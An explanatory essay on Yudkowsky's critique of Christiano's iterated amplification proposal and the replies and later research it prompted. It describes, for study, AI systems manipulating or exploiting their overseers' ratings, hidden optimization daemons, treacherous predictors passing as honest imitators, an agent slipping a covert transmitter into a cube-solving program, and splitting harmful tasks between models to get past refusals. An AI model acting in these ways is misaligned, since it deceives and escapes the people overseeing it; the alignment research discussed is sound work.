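# Yudkowsky's "Challenges to Christiano's Capability Amplification Proposal" and Christiano's Reply

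## What Christiano proposed and what Yudkowsky said it must achieve

Iterated amplification is a proposed method for training AI systems to do work that no person could do, or even check, alone. It is meant to keep those systems aligned, meaning that they try to do what the people they work for want. Paul Christiano, who has a doctorate in theoretical computer science from Berkeley, devised the method. He was working on alignment at OpenAI when 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, interviewed him for its podcast. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, and has long argued that superhuman AI would by default end in catastrophe. In 2018 Yudkowsky wrote a long critique of the method, and Christiano replied within the text. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, counted iterated amplification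 among the "major contenders".

### The procedure

A machine-learning system learns from a training signal, a measure of how good its outputs are. A program can compute the signal for Go, and a person can supply it for labelling photographs. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) addresses tasks where neither can provide the signal, such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. Developers usually use a proxy for these tasks, such as the satisfaction users report, but an agent rewarded for that may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

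Ajeya Cotra described the same difficulty as a trade-off in *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, one of the two accounts of the scheme that Yudkowsky set out to answer. An agent that searches freely for whatever earns reward may find strategies no human would think of, but it is optimizing a proxy. An agent that copies a person is much less likely to go wrong, and it is also stuck at roughly the person's level. Christiano wanted the safety of copying without that ceiling. One line states the method:

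A[n+1] = Distill(Amplify(H, A[n]))

H is a human, and A[n] is the agent after n rounds of training. "Amplify" means that H works on a problem with many copies of A[n]. This step is called capability amplification because the group should be able to do more than one copy could. "Distill" means training a single, faster agent to behave as the whole group does. That agent is A[n+1], and the next round starts from it.

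Christiano and colleagues give the example of deciding which of two designs for a city's public transit is better. Suppose A[0] has learned, by copying H, to answer small questions such as what a comparable project cost.

In the first round, H takes on a slightly bigger question, which is which design will cost more to build. H asks one copy of A[0] to find comparable projects and estimate their costs, and another to work out how the present project differs from them. H reads both answers and writes a reply. Once H and the copies have answered many questions this way, engineers train A[1] to produce the reply without breaking the question into parts.

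In the second round, H asks which design has the lower total cost. Some copies of A[1] compare construction costs, which each can now do in a single step. Others compare maintenance, estimate the disruption to the city, and consider how to weigh money spent now against money spent later. H combines their answers, and A[2] learns to give the combined answer directly. A round or so later, H can combine the cost comparison with a comparison of usefulness and a search for risks to address the original question.

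Nobody in this example tells the agent which design is really better. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) treats the combined answer as a guess that stands in for the correct one during training. Value judgments, such as which risks a city should accept, enter through the way H weighs the pieces, so H stays in the loop throughout. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, also points out this feature. Cotra compares the method to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, which uses its own quick guesses about good moves to search ahead and then learns to predict what the search found. Transit planning has no outside standard comparable to winning a game of Go, and Christiano and colleagues call this lack the key difference.

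The method gets its power from repetition. A commenter on Cotra's post gave a simple example in which the starting agent contributes nothing and H always works with two copies of the current agent. A[n] then imitates a group of 2ⁿ − 1 people, which is one person after the first round, three after the second and 1,023 after the tenth, even though each round adds only one layer of delegation and produces only one trained agent.

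In October 2018, some months after the exchange with Yudkowsky appeared, Christiano's team published a first test on five toy problems, with a hand-written program in place of H. One problem gave the network a rule for shuffling 64 items and asked where an item would land after many shuffles. The program could only split 2k shuffles into k shuffles followed by k more. Christiano and colleagues found that the network learned all five tasks almost as quickly as networks trained on the correct answers, using about twice the computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the splitting program, while ordinary training took tens of millions of examples. So the loop can improve the network without giving it correct answers to train on, at least when every split is a good one. The team said the experiment did not show whether people can split up interesting real problems. Errors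 also built up a little with depth, because a hard answer comes out right only if several easier ones do.

### Why the overseer matters

When people train an AI on their own judgments, the agent improves but the judges don't. Eventually the agent can do things they cannot follow, and their approval becomes a poor guide to its behavior. In Christiano's scheme, the overseer is H together with copies of the current agent, so it improves along with the agent. Christiano and colleagues describe this group as "modestly smarter" than a single copy throughout training, so the agent is always learning from a target that keeps improving. In the comments below Yudkowsky's *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Christiano added that even if amplification failed, developers could use a system nearly as smart as the new one to guide its training. He therefore thought it unreasonable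 to assume a huge gap between overseer and agent, as MIRI's arguments tended to do.

Alignment should then carry over by induction, from each trustworthy agent to a trustworthy group and on to the next agent. Cotra wrote that for this to work, neither distillation nor amplification can lose anything important that H values or introduce misaligned optimization. At least some people must also be capable enough that, with unlimited time, memory and assistants like themselves, they could eventually solve anything an arbitrarily intelligent system could. Cotra considered these conditions necessary but probably not sufficient. The scheme was a template, and nobody had yet fully specified its amplification and distillation procedures.

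### How the text came about

Yudkowsky wrote the critique on 16 March 2018. MIRI (2018) published it nearly unedited on its blog on 19 May, with Christiano's comments and replies inserted, and cross-posted it to LessWrong. Yudkowsky warned that he might be criticizing a straw version of the proposal, and he did not claim he could state Christiano's view in a way Christiano would accept. Christiano replied that he largely agreed with Yudkowsky's account of the problems, but not with his account of what Christiano currently believed.

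When Yudkowsky wrote, Christiano had already offered $10,000, in *Prize for probable problems*, for the best evidence that his approach was doomed, with a deadline of 20 April. Wei Dai won $5,000 for points about how hard it is to learn corrigibility (a disposition to accept correction and to keep overseers informed and in charge) in small pieces. Eric Langlois won $3,000 for arguing that a system can remain open to attack even when each of its parts sees too little to be corrupted. The user William_S won $2,000 for explaining a design constraint that makes the scheme look less promising.

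The announcement also listed obstacles that Christiano thought might make the approach fail. Some parts of human thinking might be too big to learn safely from a person, yet impossible to divide. Some errors might grow with each round of amplification. Amplification might also not get around the fundamental problems MIRI studies, and so work only once researchers understand thinking much more deeply. Yudkowsky was therefore criticizing weaknesses that Christiano had already acknowledged, and the two disagreed about how likely those weaknesses were to make the approach fail.

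### The objection and the list of conditions

Yudkowsky's overall complaint was that whenever he raised a difficulty, Christiano had a reply that addressed it in isolation but seemed to make another difficulty worse. Yudkowsky wrote that he could find no "consistent simultaneous setting of the variables" under which the whole scheme worked.

One such variable is how long each copied person gets to think. As Yudkowsky understood the plan, the limit was a day, because trainers could not collect enough examples if each one took a month. But a day is very little time to learn anything difficult. Another variable is how exact the copy is. A perfect copy would require enormous resources, and one made with far fewer may not keep the original's good character.

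It was unclear even how capable the first agent, A[0], would be. Cotra's account assumed that it would be nearly as capable as a human, while Yudkowsky had gathered from Christiano that the agents would be less intelligent than an average person. A commenter later called Cotra's assumption misleading and reported that Christiano had said he would probably correct it. Confusion about the scheme persisted into 2020, when *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* found no resource that was both easy to understand and complete.

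The complaint is fair against a finished design, since individually good answers are no use if they can't all be true at once. It is weaker against a template with unspecified parts, because in 2018 the lack of a consistent way to fill them in could mean either that none exists or that nobody had worked one out.

Yudkowsky did say what would change his mind. He called a copy of a person with some degree of imperfection D a "D-imitation", and a similarly imperfect copy of a system built from such copies a "DD-imitation". The second kind matters because every round after the first distills a group that already contains copies. He would take a practical interest in the scheme, he wrote, if he believed all of the following:

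1. Developers can build AIs powerful enough to learn both kinds of copy before some other, unaligned AI ends the world.
2. Both kinds robustly keep the goodness of the people copied, despite the imperfection.
3. Copies working together are capable enough for a "pivotal act", Yudkowsky's term for an achievement large enough to prevent a later AI catastrophe. The alignment of the parts also has to steer the whole, and all of this must survive further imperfect copying.
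4. Developers can trust the AI that does the copying, or can get faithful copies out of a collection of AIs that they mostly do not trust.

On the last point, Yudkowsky asked why developers who know how to make one very powerful AI copy people faithfully wouldn't use that knowledge to align a powerful AI directly. If they instead have to rely on untrusted AIs, he said, they need samples of real human behaviour from trustworthy people to catch the dishonest ones. He suggested a budget of about 100 vetted people and thought even that was a lot to ask. The extra computing also had to be limited, with a slowdown closer to 20-fold than a millionfold, because he did not expect a careful project to have anything like a millionfold advantage over its rivals.

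A plan that used millions of people would need a trustworthy way of organizing them and a government fit to run it. Yudkowsky did not believe in such governments, but he asked to settle the technical points first because he worried that arguing about governments would make a technical disagreement look political. Christiano agreed that the dispute was almost entirely technical. He thought the plan could still work if it needed a million people, given what those people would have to do. He was stricter than Yudkowsky about speed and considered even a tenfold slowdown "almost totally doomed".

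Yudkowsky expected one of three outcomes from an attempt at Christiano's method. A project that waited for enough computing power and enough human samples would never start. One that used weak AIs to imitate people would fail, and one that used a superintelligence would kill everyone. He thought his objections together meant that the method could not produce a powerful aligned AI unless its builders already had an aligned superintelligence.

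### Christiano's reply, and the money

Christiano accepted the difficulties as legitimate, but he did not see why Yudkowsky thought they were so hard, apparently about as hard as solving alignment from scratch. He argued that most of them would affect any other approach too. Researchers would still need to know which kinds of optimization cause harm, prevent optimization daemons (unintended goal-seeking processes that arise inside a trained system), and make sure that an output that does its job was not also optimized for something else.

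MIRI's research programme at the time, agent foundations, was the obvious alternative. It covered questions such as how an agent can trust the successors it builds, how it should make decisions, how it can learn about a world that contains it, and how it should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved. Christiano expected this work to help a little, but he did not think it would make the hard problems qualitatively easier, and he thought it looked like "procrastinating on the key difficulties". He thought it could help more if researchers meant to avoid large-scale machine learning altogether, but he considered avoiding it a very serious handicap. He had experienced steady progress on problems that he did not think were hard in the way that famous open problems in computer science are.

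A commenter on LessWrong disputed part of this, arguing that the choice was less stark than Christiano had made it because Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, expected an aligned AI to combine ordinary machine learning with quite different components. The commenter thought the deeper disagreement was over whether the machine-learning tools of 2018 could solve the central problems at all.

Christiano's comparison with other plans doesn't refute Yudkowsky's main claim, because iterated amplification could be the best plan available and still have no version that works. Yudkowsky did not claim that MIRI had something better. He wrote that he could not point to any MIRI paper that works to align an AGI, an AI with general abilities at or above the human level, and he thought it odd to expect a workable scheme from anyone at that stage. He considered it rare for an idea to directly address even one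 difficulty, and he thought Christiano's insight that trustworthy imitation of people would avert many of the usual disasters might prove vital. He still recommended that donors give Christiano as much money as Christiano said he could use, and wished that Christiano knew how to use more.

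## Combining many limited agents: whether alignment and understanding carry over

Yudkowsky's first objection was to the amplification step. He argued that a group of well-meaning members can do things that none of them would want. He expected Christiano to agree that the argument needed a further assumption, but he could not tell what it was.

### The clerk in the Chinese Room

Yudkowsky borrowed a thought experiment from the philosopher John Searle. A person who speaks only English follows written rules for marking and moving pieces of paper, and this produces a fluent conversation in Chinese. Searle argued that the system doesn't understand Chinese because the person inside it doesn't. Yudkowsky thinks the system can understand Chinese even though the person doesn't, so something true of the parts can be false of the whole. He saw no reason why alignment should carry over to the whole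 more reliably than ignorance of Chinese does. For example, if the conversation is a restaurant order, the person's taste in food has no effect on what arrives.

Yudkowsky once asked Christiano what a large group would look like before training compressed it into a single agent. Christiano described people who each live for one day and pass around one another's phone numbers, with nobody aware of the overall picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". He thinks an agent's alignment applies only to things the agent understands. A clerk with good values will refuse to help poison someone if the clerk can tell that the form on the desk involves poison. Permission to break the rules wouldn't help much, because the clerk wouldn't know when to break them.

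Christiano replied that he had never argued that a whole is good because its parts are good. He wrote that "unalignment isn't a thing that magically happens" and that it comes from specific optimization pressures. He therefore wanted to start with weak agents that do not optimize for outcomes their overseers don't want, combine them in ways that add capability without introducing such optimization, and repeat the process.

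A commenter below Yudkowsky's critique took this as a claim that the pressure was gone, and objected that even human employees work against their employers' interests. Christiano replied that he had stated a goal, and that human employees come with a great deal of such pressure from their evolutionary history. He also listed ways the pressure could return. People in the group might optimize hard for something to stay competitive, some ideas might spread merely because they are good at spreading, and the human whom the agents copy might sometimes pursue harmful ends. Christiano said he was struggling with all of these problems but believed there were plausible approaches.

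I would not call that a rebuttal of the objection, and neither did he.

The Chinese Room shows that a group can lose its members' alignment, and Christiano's answer is an account of what would have to be true for the group to keep it. Another commenter pointed to ordinary companies, which produce things no single employee could and go only moderately wrong. The commenter attributed this to executives having a rough idea of the whole. The one-day callers had no such idea, although the human at the top of Christiano's group at least sees how the original question is split.

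### A method nobody in the group could understand

When Christiano challenged Yudkowsky to name something Christiano's system could not do, Yudkowsky chose the invention of Hessian-free optimization. This is a way of training neural networks that uses information about how the slope of the error changes, without writing out the enormous table of second derivatives (the Hessian). The technique was already out of fashion, but he picked it because it has no everyday metaphor: a teacher can explain a second derivative as acceleration, but no comparable explanation will let someone who doesn't know calculus use this method in a design.

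The group consists of copies of one agent, each of which runs for at most a day. The agent is smart, starts out knowing only arithmetic, and can understand algebra by evening. Yudkowsky asked how such agents could ever invent the method together.

They could do it by blindly operating a Turing machine, a simple device that can run any program by following rules one symbol at a time. The intelligence would then be in the program, and the agents would be like an immortal dog trained to work the machine. Their good character could not affect whether the program used its knowledge for good or evil. The group could also run an evolutionary search for whatever its members approve of. Yudkowsky expected a search much smarter than the members to manipulate them into approving. Christiano agreed that aligned agents can carry out unaligned optimization, and that this would put everyone "back to square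 one". He thought the real disagreement was about how far people can divide up thinking.

Eric Langlois's winning entry in *Prize for probable problems* explains how easily a group of limited agents could become a Turing machine. In one version of Christiano's scheme, each member sees very little information, so that no input can corrupt anyone, and members pass around pointers to information they don't read. Langlois noted that one pointer could hold the machine's tape and another its current position on the tape. The group could then run any program hidden in the input, even though every member behaved properly. Attackers already do something similar to ordinary software by stringing together fragments of a machine's existing code without changing them. William Saunders added that limiting what each member sees may also make it harder for the group to notice a malicious input. How much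 this matters depends on how hard such inputs are to find, which Langlois did not try to estimate.

### Go, and the missing outside check

Christiano had offered AlphaGo, which learns from its own searches, as a model of amplification. Yudkowsky agreed that the program improves this way but thought the comparison left out the rules of Go, which keep the process on course by determining who won.

He proposed a different Go program to illustrate this. It is a recurrent network, which feeds its internal state back into itself, and its moves get somewhat better the longer it runs. A naive amplifier trains a second network to jump straight to the state the first one reaches after 100 steps, runs the first network for another 200 steps from there, trains again, and so on. The naive amplifier expects the result to keep trying to win, since the original was trying to win. But nothing in the procedure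 checks moves against the results of games, so the network's own evaluation is the only measure of how well it is playing. If the original stops improving after a while, amplification can go no further than the original would have gone with unlimited time.

A commenter on *Prize for probable problems* listed other ways in which AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, is an easier case. The part of the system that plays the overseer's role is a fixed calculation. It takes the entire board as input, needs no help from the agent, and always gives the right answer, and the agent can't choose which part of the board the calculation uses. A human overseer who depends on copies of the agent for information has none of these advantages. The commenter suggested removing them from AlphaZero one at a time to see whether training became unstable. That experiment would have been informative and would have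 needed few resources.

Christiano conceded that amplification works no better than letting the human think for arbitrarily long. This did not trouble him, because he expected people, even people with little time each, to converge eventually on good enough answers to the questions we face. Yudkowsky granted that a civilization of long-lived Paul Christianos could do nice things. He was much less hopeful about the group he thought Christiano was proposing, people with an IQ of 90 who live for one day, and was not sure they would ever invent fire or the wheel.

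### How small the pieces can be

Christiano calls the ideal version of his group HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". It is an imaginary tree of people in which each person answers a question with the help of copies of themselves, who can consult further copies. A commenter on Yudkowsky's critique doubted that such a tree could do new science safely, and gave the example of working out how to upload a human mind to a computer and run it 10,000 times faster. The commenter argued that however the tree divided this problem, solving it would take the equivalent of at least a year of a competent scientist's reasoning, much of it building on ideas discovered along the way. If no single person could hold those ideas, the reasoning would happen in the messages between people, and the people would be "human transistors" in an AGI they did not know how to make safe.

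Christiano asked whether the commenter really thought that 100,000 scientists working for a week each, one after another, for a total of about 1,900 years, could not match one scientist working for a year. He wrote that different people can try different approaches, and that judging an approach breaks down into checking many separate constraints and steps.

The commenter conceded this, but not for shorter periods. Ten million scientists with ten minutes each have about 190 years in total, yet the commenter did not think they could match one scientist with a week, unless they acted as transistors. Someone with a week can spend a day or two learning what the others have found and the rest adding to it, while someone with ten minutes runs out of time before catching up. The disagreement is then about how much time each person needs, rather than about principle, and the one-day limit that Yudkowsky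 attributed to Christiano falls awkwardly between ten minutes and a week.

Christiano's answer was to divide the knowledge as well as the work. A theory might be "the one thing that satisfies both A and B", with one person responsible for A and another for B. He recognized that some kinds of thinking resist this:

- **Sudden insight.** The group could replace it with a brute-force search through possible solutions, but a powerful search may turn up a proposal that fools whoever evaluates it. The group therefore needs a secure way to evaluate proposals.
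- **Theories that predict well for reasons nobody can follow.** Such a theory might contain an optimization daemon. Christiano hoped the group could still examine the theory's internal reasoning piece by piece, since a daemon has to think about how to subvert the system in order to do it.
- **Skills that exist only in a trained brain.** The group would have to learn these again from scratch. What matters then is whether people without the training could get there eventually.

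Another commenter worried about how much information one worker must hand to the next. Some procedures are easy to hand over. In the simplex algorithm, a standard method for finding the best solution under a set of constraints, a single table records everything the next worker needs. Creative science may be harder to hand over. The commenter imagined each scientist spending a whole week digesting the work so far and then vanishing, to be replaced by another who would do the same.

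Christiano replied that many agents could hold the information between them, and that it would be fine for the group to repeat work because only the trained agent has to be fast. He asked for examples of knowledge that could not be divided this way. Yudkowsky had once suggested calculus, but Christiano thought it a poor example because people can pass around anything they can write down formally, and intuition only helps them reach the answer sooner. He granted, though, that people who merely manipulate formulas may not be able to tell whether a theory is just making predictions or doing something evil.

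That seems to me the weakest point in the reply.

Yudkowsky's concern was whether a group that divides up the work would keep its members' values, even if it may well be able to understand calculus. On the question of values, Christiano has to rely on the group's ability to inspect its own theories. The commenter who raised the problem of handing over information made the related complaint that if members simply carry out their assigned steps, their individual alignment hardly matters, and everything depends on whoever designed the procedure. The commenter thought that designing a safe procedure would then be about as hard as the original alignment problem.

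### The experiments

Christiano wanted to settle the matter by experiment, but he could not test the Hessian-free example itself because he considered inventing new algorithms "way, way beyond the scope of existing ML". He thought there was a good chance that people could learn to break such tasks into tiny pieces without acting as transistors, and he expected good demonstrations within one or two years. For hard tasks, the demonstrations would be partial, with people leaving some branches of the reasoning as stubs and filling in any branch that a sceptic challenged.

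Two years later a commenter asked whether the demonstrations had appeared, and Christiano said he didn't think they had. He reported reasonable progress on some physics questions, but said it was much slower than he had hoped. He considered these questions easier than the Hessian-free problem but thought they raised basically the same difficulties. He had changed his mind mostly about people, institutions and getting things done. He invited the commenter to check again in a year and to count a lack of improvement as further evidence.

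Christiano's team's 2018 experiment on toy problems did not settle the question, because a hand-written program did all the splitting. Ought, a nonprofit that studied how to divide up reasoning, worked with people instead. *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020) describes its experiments with short, structured arguments for claims about movie reviews. Each participant saw one step of an argument, without the review or the other steps, and judged whether it was sound. The group caught some of the invalid arguments, but participants disagreed a lot about individual steps, and Ought called the method brittle even for arguments with only a few steps. Movie reviews are much simpler than calculus, so this was a discouraging start, although better instructions might have reduced the disagreement.

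Beth Barnes and Christiano described a more fundamental difficulty in *Debate update* (2020), which concerns debate, a related method in which two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge. A dishonest debater can build a long argument that contains a mistake without either side knowing where it is. Suppose the argument has 100 steps and one is wrong. The honest debater can say that there must be a mistake but can only guess where, and will pick a sound step 99 times out of 100. To the judge, this looks just like a bad critic attacking a sound argument. Amplification also relies on people checking small pieces of a large argument, so the finding counts against Christiano's hope that a group can inspect any theory piece by piece.

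Language models have since made it possible to divide work much more finely. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson et al., 2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs between pegs one disc at a time. The 20-disc version takes 1,048,575 moves. Each move was chosen by a separate set of model calls, which voted until one answer was far enough ahead, and the system made no mistakes. This answers the worry that small errors must pile up over a long chain, at least where each step has a clear right answer. However, the researchers supplied the strategy, so the models, like Yudkowsky's clerks, followed a procedure that somebody else understood.

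Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024), came closer to testing alignment. They split harmful tasks between a strong model that refuses harmful requests and a weak model that often doesn't. The strong model did the difficult parts that looked innocent, and the weak one did the easy parts that were openly harmful. The pair succeeded far more often than either model alone. The strong model's good behavior gave no protection, because nothing in its parts of the task showed what they were for. The result supports Yudkowsky's premise about understanding, but it doesn't show that Christiano's scheme would fail, because his scheme has a trusted human split the tasks, not a hostile one.

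### Large groups of strong agents

AI systems can now do the kind of work that Christiano described as out of reach in 2018. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* reports that in October 2026 OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms for the Fourier transform, a basic operation in signal processing, that need very slightly fewer steps than the standard method's n log n. A month earlier, according to Live Science, about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours by proving that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force.

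In *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform*, Ruthenis calls the Navier–Stokes result "conceptually stale" and thinks that language models are still bad at work that needs new concepts. If that is right, the result has little bearing on Yudkowsky's example, which Yudkowsky chose because it required a concept that nobody in the group had. But this is one forum user's judgment, and a faster Fourier transform would ordinarily count as a new algorithm.

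The stronger reason for caution is that neither result came from agents like Yudkowsky's, which could barely manage algebra. Each of OpenAI's agents already knew a great deal of advanced mathematics before it joined the group. Their success shows what many capable agents can do together, but not whether weak agents can combine into something that understands more than they do. It also doesn't show whether the group kept its members' values. A computer checked the Navier–Stokes proof, much as the rules of Go determine who won, so the proof would be just as correct if every agent that worked on it had been misaligned.

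## Imitating a person: exact copies, inexact copies and their cost

Distillation, the other half of each round, trains an agent by imitation, and Yudkowsky found this the most interesting part of the scheme. An AI that copied a person exactly would be as aligned as that person. He was willing to call Christiano reasonably aligned, and said he was "pretty much okay" with someone giving Christiano the keys to the universe, expecting that Christiano would later give them back. Reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for winning a person's approval, does not assure that the agent will be as aligned as the person.

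### The Rubik's Cube program

An exact copy would also avoid what Yudkowsky called the X-and-only-X problem. Suppose developers want an AI to write a program that solves Rubik's Cubes. They can run each program it writes on scrambled cubes, count the moves and reward the AI for short solutions. But the program might also make the computer give off mobile-phone signals by manipulating its memory. The test wouldn't reveal this, because it only measures how well the program solves cubes.

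Here X is solving the cube, which is easy to check. The developers want a program optimized for X and nothing else, but they can't write a simple score for that. A careful team must first solve new basic problems, which a careless team can skip by training on the score it has. Yudkowsky thought the problem was solvable, but he counted it among a class of added difficulties that could plausibly delay a careful project by two years.

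Christiano attributed the problem to the agent's own goals. In his terms, reinforcement learning that optimizes an agent only for X can produce an agent that pursues Y. For example, an agent that wanted to reach the outside world might write excellent cube solvers because training rewards them, and add the transmitter for its own purposes. A person without that goal would leave the transmitter out, and so would an exact copy of that person.

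### Why exactness is expensive

Yudkowsky argued that it would be easier to build a program that beats Shuusaku, a nineteenth-century Japanese Go master, than one whose games a scholar could not tell from his. A commenter explained that many ways of playing Go are as good as Shuusaku's, but perhaps only one is indistinguishable from his. Similarly, a person is much smarter than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper, because the imitator needs all the calculator's abilities as well as their own.

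To learn a perfect copy of a person, an AI would have to be able to represent something equivalent to a whole human brain. Yudkowsky saw no way for such an AI to be less than a superintelligence. If so, other developers could build a dangerous AI well before anyone could build this one. The scheme also couldn't make the copying AI safe, because developers would need that AI before they could start.

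They might try to keep it in strict isolation. Yudkowsky wrote that they then couldn't let it choose which questions to ask people, and that it would have to learn from examples somebody else had picked.

The alternative is a rougher copy made by a weaker AI. How much safety this loses depends on how the copy differs from the original. If developers knew that the copy behaved exactly like Christiano "but 5 IQ points dumber", Yudkowsky would feel fairly safe from hidden transmitters. If they knew only that the copy passed a Turing test, meaning that a human judge can't tell it from a person, he thought the protection would be gone, because the copy could do anything a judge would fail to notice. He also had little faith that a copy would be safe just because its outputs were numerically close to the original's, since a clever adversary can do a lot of damage with small changes to an output.

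Even a modest target looked dangerous to Yudkowsky. His example was an AI that copies people with an IQ of 90 for one day, well enough that the copies stay good when organized into a huge bureaucracy. He thought this AI would need to be able to think about whole systems roughly as complex as those people, and would also have to learn to copy the bureaucracy.

### The plan without exact copies

Christiano agreed that perfect imitation would solve the X-and-only-X problem, but he thought it implausible and said his approach did not depend on it. He expected imperfect copies to "mess up all over the place". He wanted every error to be of the "5 IQ points dumber" kind, making a copy less competent without giving it harmful aims, and he proposed two techniques to ensure this.

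With the first, informed oversight, a smarter overseer judges the agent and has some access to the agent's reasoning. For example, engineers might train a second agent, which shares part of the first agent's network, to explain what the first is doing. Arbital's *Informed oversight* explains why a smarter overseer isn't enough without this access. An agent that maximizes its rating does what the overseer wants only if the rating estimates the action's real value well enough that the agent can't exploit the rating's errors. Even a smarter overseer will find it hard to rate actions that well. If an agent defending a computer network sends out a string of bits, for example, the overseer can see every bit and still not know whether they are harmless.

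A commenter on a later discussion asked why the overseer couldn't give a low rating to anything it did not understand. The answer was that this rule would forbid every action that works for reasons that are very hard to discover. The same commenter pointed out that an attack on the overseer could arise without anyone planning it. Training might favor a line of thought merely because it happens to trigger a flaw in the overseer's judgment, in which case the agent's reasoning would contain no plan for the overseer to find. Another participant hoped to catch such attacks by inspecting earlier versions of the agent, assuming that training changes the agent slowly.

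The second technique is meant to prevent disasters in situations that training did not cover. Christiano wanted it to prevent only malign failures, in which a system uses its intelligence to do something harmful, and would tolerate ordinary mistakes. He had three methods in mind.

Adversarial training uses a second system to look for inputs that make the agent fail badly, and trains the agent on them. Christiano pointed out that some failures will always escape the search. If the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds to find, the thirtieth takes about 34 years, and it may occur in real use before then.

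Verification means proving mathematically that no input leads to bad behavior. It requires an exact statement of what counts as bad, which nobody knows how to write. Christiano suggested that a slow, trusted model of the overseer could serve as that statement.

Transparency means looking inside the agent. Christiano argued that training makes a part of a network intelligent only if that part does something during training, so a capacity for intelligent sabotage should leave traces that an overseer could look for. He also warned against relying too much on transparency, because developers who keep removing the bad plans they find may end up with an agent whose bad plans they can't read.

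*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, from 2022, tested the first method. The researchers trained a filter to reject story continuations in which somebody gets hurt, and paid people to find continuations that slipped through. Adversarial training doubled the time these people needed to find one, from 13 to 26 minutes when they had a tool to help them. This is an improvement, but far from the near-certainty that Christiano's plan requires.

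Christiano considered two of the techniques he needed, informed oversight and worst-case reliability, to be hard. He told Yudkowsky that if someone convinced him that either was impossible, he would be "largely convinced" that he was doomed. His answer to the dilemma about exact copies therefore depends on solving both of these open problems. He also needed amplification to work, since it supplies the smarter overseer. A commenter thought the agents might have considerable room for error if they only had to be helpful and corrigible. The commenter argued that humans who tried hard to help an alien civilization would get many details of alien life wrong, but could probably recognize and avoid the few kinds of mistake that would destroy it.

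### Finding an honest copier in a crowd

In an earlier conversation, Christiano had mentioned another way to get faithful copies from untrusted AIs. As Yudkowsky remembered it, developers would train a million different predictors of human behavior, in the hope that at least one had faithful prediction as its only goal. They would find cases where the predictors disagreed, check what a real person did, and discard the predictors that were wrong.

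Yudkowsky estimated how many checks this would take. Suppose the group of copied people sends 10¹⁵ messages, and a dishonest predictor can corrupt the result by tampering with 10⁹ of them. It then needs to give its fake messages only one millionth of the total probability, and it takes that millionth away from the messages a real person might send. Each time the developers sample a real person, the dishonest predictor has given the true answer a probability lower by a factor of 1 − 10⁻⁶. After N samples, the odds against it are

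1 / (1 − 10⁻⁶)ᴺ ≈ e^(N/1,000,000) to 1

A million samples therefore give odds of only e to 1, or about 2.7 to 1. Seven million give about 1,100 to 1. But among a million predictors, some can make risky predictions about what people will say, and about a thousand of them could gain a 1,000-to-1 advantage by luck. Fourteen million samples give about 1.2 million to 1, so the odds against even those thousand would be more than 1,000 to 1. Each sample is one person thinking for a day, so 14 million samples amount to about 38,000 years of thinking. Yudkowsky suspected, without being sure, that developers would need this many samples for every bad predictor they wanted to remove.

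He also doubted that they could compare the predictors at all, since no predictor can write out a probability for every message a person might send, but he acknowledged that he might be missing a mathematical trick. Language models have since removed part of this difficulty. They assign a probability to each successive piece of text, and multiplying these gives the probability of a particular message without listing the probabilities of all the others.

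Christiano's best guess was that a constant number of samples per bad predictor would be enough, under plausible assumptions. He didn't derive this, but called it a tricky math problem and said people are good at those. One way to avoid running a million predictors was to use an implicit ensemble, in which a single network stands in for a great many of them.

By 2018 Christiano had nonetheless become pessimistic about large ensembles, partly because he thought a million predictors wouldn't be enough. In a comment on *Prize for probable problems*, he said people at MIRI had persuaded him that an honest predictor might take a fairly large number of extra bits to specify. Each extra bit roughly halves the chance that a predictor picked at random is honest. A million is about 2²⁰, so a million predictors would probably include an honest one only if honesty took no more than about 20 extra bits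 to specify. Christiano pointed out that he had offered the ensemble only as one possible approach, so Yudkowsky's calculation counts against a method that Christiano had already largely given up.

### Later proofs

In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) found a way to limit the harm a bad predictor can do before anyone has identified it. Their imitator keeps a list of possible models of the person and considers only the most probable ones. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it. If one model gives two actions probabilities of 70% and 30%, and another gives them 50% each, the imitator takes the first action with probability 50% and the second with probability 30%. In the remaining 20% of cases, the person decides.

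Under this rule, a dishonest model can't get the imitator to send a fake message that the true model would almost never send, if the true model is among those the imitator takes seriously. It can only make the imitator ask for help more often. Cohen and colleagues proved that anything sufficiently unlikely with the person in charge stays unlikely with the imitator in charge, and that requests for help become rare over time. The proof covers environments that never reset, where one mistake can change everything that follows.

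They also ran a small example in which a travel agent picks restaurants for three fussy clients. The imitator began with about half a million possible models of the agent. Over 32,768 time steps, roughly 12,000 of which called for a recommendation, the imitator asked for help about 487 times on average. No client quit in any of the 20 runs.

The proof assumes that the true model of the person is on the imitator's list from the start. This assumption is mild in theory, because the list can be infinite and include every program that runs in a reasonable time, but nobody could run such a list in practice. The designers also have to estimate the true model's initial probability to decide how many rival models the imitator should consider. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) proves a related result for an agent that starts with no knowledge and can ask a mentor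 what to do. Under standard assumptions, the agent performs nearly as well as the mentor and gradually stops needing help, even when some errors are irreparable.

In comments on michaelcohen's *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), a forum post presenting work by Cohen and colleagues, Christiano raised the question of how many requests for help their method would need. In one version that he discussed with another commenter, the number depends on the ratio of the treacherous models' initial probability to the true model's. If the true model takes 100 more bits to specify than the treacherous ones, this ratio is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Christiano did not find a 100-bit difference surprising for models that might be a trillion bits long.

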